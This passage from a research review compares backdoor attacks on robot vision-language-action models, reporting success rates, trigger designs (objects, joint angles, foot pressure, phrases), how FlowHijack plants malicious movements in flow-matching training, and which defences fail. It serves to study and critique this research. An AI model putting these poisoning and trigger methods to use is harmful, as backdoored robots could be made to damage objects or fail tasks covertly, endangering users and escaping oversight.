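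| Model and trigger | ASR, plain poisoning (%) | ASR, with second stage (%) | False activations, plain poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 47.6 | 77.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 40.2 | 59.2 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3, knife | 46.5 | 74.1 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3, vase | 69.0 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o, knife | 32.4 | – | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, vase | 55.8 | – | 19.5 |

The second stage raised the attack success rate by 12 to 30 percentage points and eliminated false activations. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support this kind of training with images, so only baseline figures are available for GPT-4o.

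The baseline is weaker than *BadNets* in that it lacks matched pairs of images that differ only in the trigger. The normal runs came from rooms without the trigger object and the attack examples came from other runs, so the model could tell them apart by other differences. This may explain why it sometimes attacked when no trigger was there. The second stage restores the matched pairs, so its gain could come from them as much as from the new training method. Training a baseline in the ordinary way on the same pairs would show how much each contributes.

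The ASR in *BEAT* also depends on how capable the agent is. When Zhan and colleagues used only the second stage, the model started the attack at the right moment almost every time, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false activations) of about 0.99. But the ASR was between 58% and 68%, because the model had not learned to carry out the whole plan. In the knife simulator, attacks often failed after the agent had noticed the knife, because it made errors in navigation or grasping, which an image classifier does not have to do. In the vase simulator, most attacks failed because the agent did not notice a small or partly hidden vase.

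With the full attack, these agents completed only 18% to 34% of users' tasks, about the same as agents fine-tuned on normal runs alone. The attacker's single task was easier to learn than the many tasks a user might set.

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, TabVLA with a red dot is closest to the original *BadNets* patch, since it pairs a small mark in the image with one fixed output. Its ASR of 88% at a poisoning rate of 4% suggests that the BadNets method transfers well when the output is simple. BackdoorVLA uses the same method but replaces the fixed output with a long movement. Its standard version combines an object in the image with a trigger phrase in the instruction, and reached an average ASR of 58.4%. The phrase alone reached 66.7%, so the object was the weaker part of the trigger. On LIBERO-Goal, the object alone had an ASR of 5.3% on OpenVLA and 2.2% on a version of π0, two widely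 used VLAs.

### Changing how a robot generates movement

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π0 itself, which uses flow matching. It starts from random noise ε and gradually turns it into a movement A. In training, the model sees mixtures of the two,

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished movement). It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces A with a malicious movement A* whenever the trigger is present, so the model learns the direction A* − ε instead. FlowHijack does this only for τ up to 0.4, when the model is setting the general course of the movement. It also keeps the speed of the malicious movement close to normal.

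An and colleagues tried two malicious movements. One forces the arm into a fixed position. The other adds a small constant error, so the gripper closes next to the object instead of on it. In both cases, they counted any failed task as a success for the attacker.

Their baseline was BadVLA, which they had to adapt because it was designed for models that predict movements step by step. The adapted version first trains the part of π0 that processes images and instructions so that it produces very different features when the trigger is present. It then freezes that part and trains the part that generates movement on clean data. This is not BadNets-style poisoning, because the model is never trained on triggered images paired with false movements.

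The table compares the two attacks when the trigger is an everyday object in an unusual state, such as an upside-down cup. FlowHijack uses the small constant error.

| LIBERO tasks | Clean model fails (%) | BadVLA, white patch (%) | BadVLA, object state (%) | FlowHijack, object state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 14.8 | 95.0 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Goal | 4.2 | 100 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Object | 1.2 | 100 | 68.9 | 73.1 |
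| Spatial | 3.2 | 100 | 13.4 | 91.1 |

When the trigger was a white patch, BadVLA matched or beat FlowHijack's constant error on all four groups of tasks. When the trigger was the object, FlowHijack led by a wide margin on two groups and by a few points on the other two. An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA struggles because image models learn to treat an upright cup and an upside-down one as nearly the same, and BadVLA has to force their features apart.

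The model learned to respond to the cup's state and not just its presence. The ASR was about 10% when the cup stood upright or lay on its side. With the cup upside down, the ASR stayed above 95% when the researchers halved or doubled the cup's size, and was at least 95% in two other positions.

A simpler version of FlowHijack resembles a BadNets baseline more closely than BadVLA does. It leaves out the part that controls speed and combines ordinary training on clean examples with training on triggered examples with false movements. Its ASR was between 67% and 100%, about the same as the full attack's. Extending the false training from τ = 0.4 to τ = 0.8, which covers most of the process, also left the ASR at 100% on the Goal tasks. Plain data poisoning would therefore probably work about as well on π0, and the special design mainly makes the movement look normal.

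### Triggers outside the camera image

A robot also reads sensors in its own body, and an attacker can use those readings as the trigger. Guo and colleagues used the starting position of a robot arm, defined by the angles of its six joints. Their attacker supplies poisoned data without knowing the victim's model, and later sets the arm to the trigger position, for example as a maintenance technician.

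The attacker looks for a small change t to the normal starting position by minimising

λ₁ × (error on the attack) + λ₂ × (error on normal runs) + λ₃‖t‖²

The attacker measures the two errors on a substitute model, and the last term penalises large changes that would make the arm look odd. A genetic algorithm tries many changes, keeps the best, combines them and repeats. For the false label, Guo and colleagues reverse every action in the demonstration. When they used random movements as labels instead, the ASR on SmolVLA, a small VLA, averaged 71% over five tasks, compared with 90% for reversed actions, and the model's success at normal tasks was 15 points lower. A consistent false label is apparently easier to learn, as with a single target class.

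Guo and colleagues tested their attack, which uses the angle of a joint as its trigger, on a real, low-cost robot arm with five models and five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate was between 89.5% and 98.3%, and it was above 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Two attacks that use visible objects as triggers had lower success rates on the same tasks, 54% to 76% for BadVLA and 36% to 71% for TrojanRobot. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to light, viewpoint and background, which change how an object looks but not the angle of a joint.

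That explanation is plausible, and the advantage largely disappeared in simulation, where such conditions vary less. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the three attacks averaged between 84% and 85%. But for the real arm, the description of the experimental set-up omits how the researchers adapted the two rival attacks, and the results don't include a failure rate for a clean model that starts from the trigger position. An unusual starting position could make even a clean model fail, which would inflate the ASR. This attacker also has to be able to reposition the arm, whereas someone using an object trigger only has to leave the object in view.

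The legged robot in *STEPTRIGGER* reads its trigger from pressure on its feet. Bumping into a wall or stopping suddenly can produce similar readings, so Zhang and colleagues included many such events in the training data with normal labels. In the test, the planner ignored 74 of 80 such events. The researchers did not test another attack as a baseline or measure success over whole runs.

The full collection has only 124 triggered samples, and the training set includes all of them, each repeated six times to make 744. The 80 triggered test samples, which the paper describes as held out from training, must therefore either have come from another source that the paper does not mention or have been in the training set as well.

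The most complex attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) requires a change in the robot arm's joint readings, a faint pattern in the image and a special word in the instruction. A different word switches the backdoor off. On two sets of recordings from real robot arms, this attack had an ASR of 71% on the first and 63% on the second. A version without the image pattern had 67% and 66%.

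Syeda and Elmahallawy also re-ran four earlier attacks on SmolVLA, none of them a plain BadNets attack. State Backdoor did better than the new attacks on both sets of recordings, at 86% and 74%. BadVLA reached 38% and 82%, TabVLA 38% and 73%, and SilentDrift 0% on both. The comparison with TabVLA and SilentDrift is unfair because the researchers poisoned only 2% of the demonstrations for those two attacks and 20% for their own. They chose 2% because the original papers had used it, but a rate that works for one model and dataset may be too low for another.

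### One attack, many success rates

BadVLA appears as a baseline in four of these papers, so its results show how much an ASR depends on the test.

| Test by | Model | Setting | BadVLA's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA | LIBERO, pixel patch | 100 |
| Guo and colleagues | OpenVLA | LIBERO | 81–89 |
| Guo and colleagues | OpenVLA | Real arm | 59–74 |
| An and colleagues | π0 | LIBERO, white patch | 95–100 |
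| An and colleagues | π0 | LIBERO, natural triggers | 11–71 |
| Guo and colleagues | π0 | Real arm | 66–76 |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | SmolVLA | Recorded frames | 38 and 82 |

Even for the same model on the same benchmark, the first two rows differ by 11 to 19 points. Differences between papers are often as large as the improvements claimed for new attacks over old ones. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, found a similar problem in 16 papers on models that combine images and text. Fourteen of them used their own datasets, and definitions of the ASR varied.

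So the gap between BackdoorVLA's 58% and the 97% or more that a *BadNets* patch achieves on CIFAR-10 is not good evidence that robots are harder to backdoor. Comparisons within each paper are fairer, because the model, the tasks and the definition of success stay the same. *BEAT* compares plain poisoning with its own method on equal terms apart from the extra training pairs. To compare a robot with a classifier, researchers would need to report how often the model responds to the trigger in a single frame, separately from how often it completes the attack. The F1 score in *BEAT* comes closest to this.

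There is little evidence from real robots. *BEAT* and *STEPTRIGGER* used only simulated robots. Syeda and Elmahallawy measured their main attacks on sets of 100 recorded frames, so these tests did not require an arm to finish a task with the trigger present. An and colleagues trained a real arm on ten tasks and report that it consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they describe only two cases and give no success rates.

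Li and colleagues ran 200 trials with a real arm and a version of π0. BackdoorVLA, triggered by a blue cube and a phrase, made the arm carry out the attacker's movement in 50% of trials, close to the 60% of normal tasks the arm completed without the trigger. TabVLA's ASR was 20%, compared with 94% for its image trigger on the same model in simulation. Rates on the real arm in *State Backdoor* were much higher, but that attack only had to make the task fail.

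Repeating a task 100 times on a robot gives a better estimate of how often an attack works than the single Post-it photograph in *BadNets*, although the trials usually use one arm in one room.

### Image-classifier defences on robots

Researchers have tried a few defences from image classification on these systems, mostly with poor results. Some of these defences had little chance of working because they act on the image and the trigger is elsewhere. Guo and colleagues put their trigger in the joint angles, and the ASR stayed at 86% when they compressed the camera images to half their quality. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful regions, lowered the average ASR only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

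The paper also reports that the attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-pruning. But it describes fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, whereas the original method removes inactive ones. The test also removed at most 10% of the neurons, because the robot's normal performance was already getting worse. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the original method would work.

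When Li and colleagues added random noise to the images that OpenVLA received, the ASR of BackdoorVLA went from 75.4% to 75.6%. This test is hard to interpret too, because noise in the image doesn't change the trigger phrase, and the phrase alone had an ASR of 86% on this model. Starting the instruction with a warning to perform only normal tasks reduced the ASR to zero, but the robot then failed every normal task.

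A VLA returns movements instead of class probabilities, so Syeda and Elmahallawy adapted STRIP to measure how much the predicted movements varied. Across 12 combinations of attack and dataset, it detected only BadVLA, and only on one dataset. A check on the distribution of the robot's actions flagged every attack, including SilentDrift, which had an ASR of zero. Because this check flagged an attack that had no effect, it might also flag harmless changes.

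An and colleagues weakened a backdoor in π0 by fine-tuning the model on clean data for 10,000 steps. The ASR fell from 100% to 68% on the Goal tasks, mostly in the first 5,000 steps, and from 73% to 56% on the Spatial tasks, with no loss of normal performance. They did not try alternating between large and small step sizes, which had nearly erased a BadNets-style backdoor from an image classifier.

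Defenders can also check a robot's movements, which a classifier does not have. An and colleagues rejected any movement that ended more than 10 centimetres from where the task required the hand to be. This cut the ASR from 100% to 18% for the attack that forces the arm into a fixed position. The attack that adds a small constant error still succeeded 82% of the time, because an error much smaller than 10 centimetres can make a gripper miss a cup.
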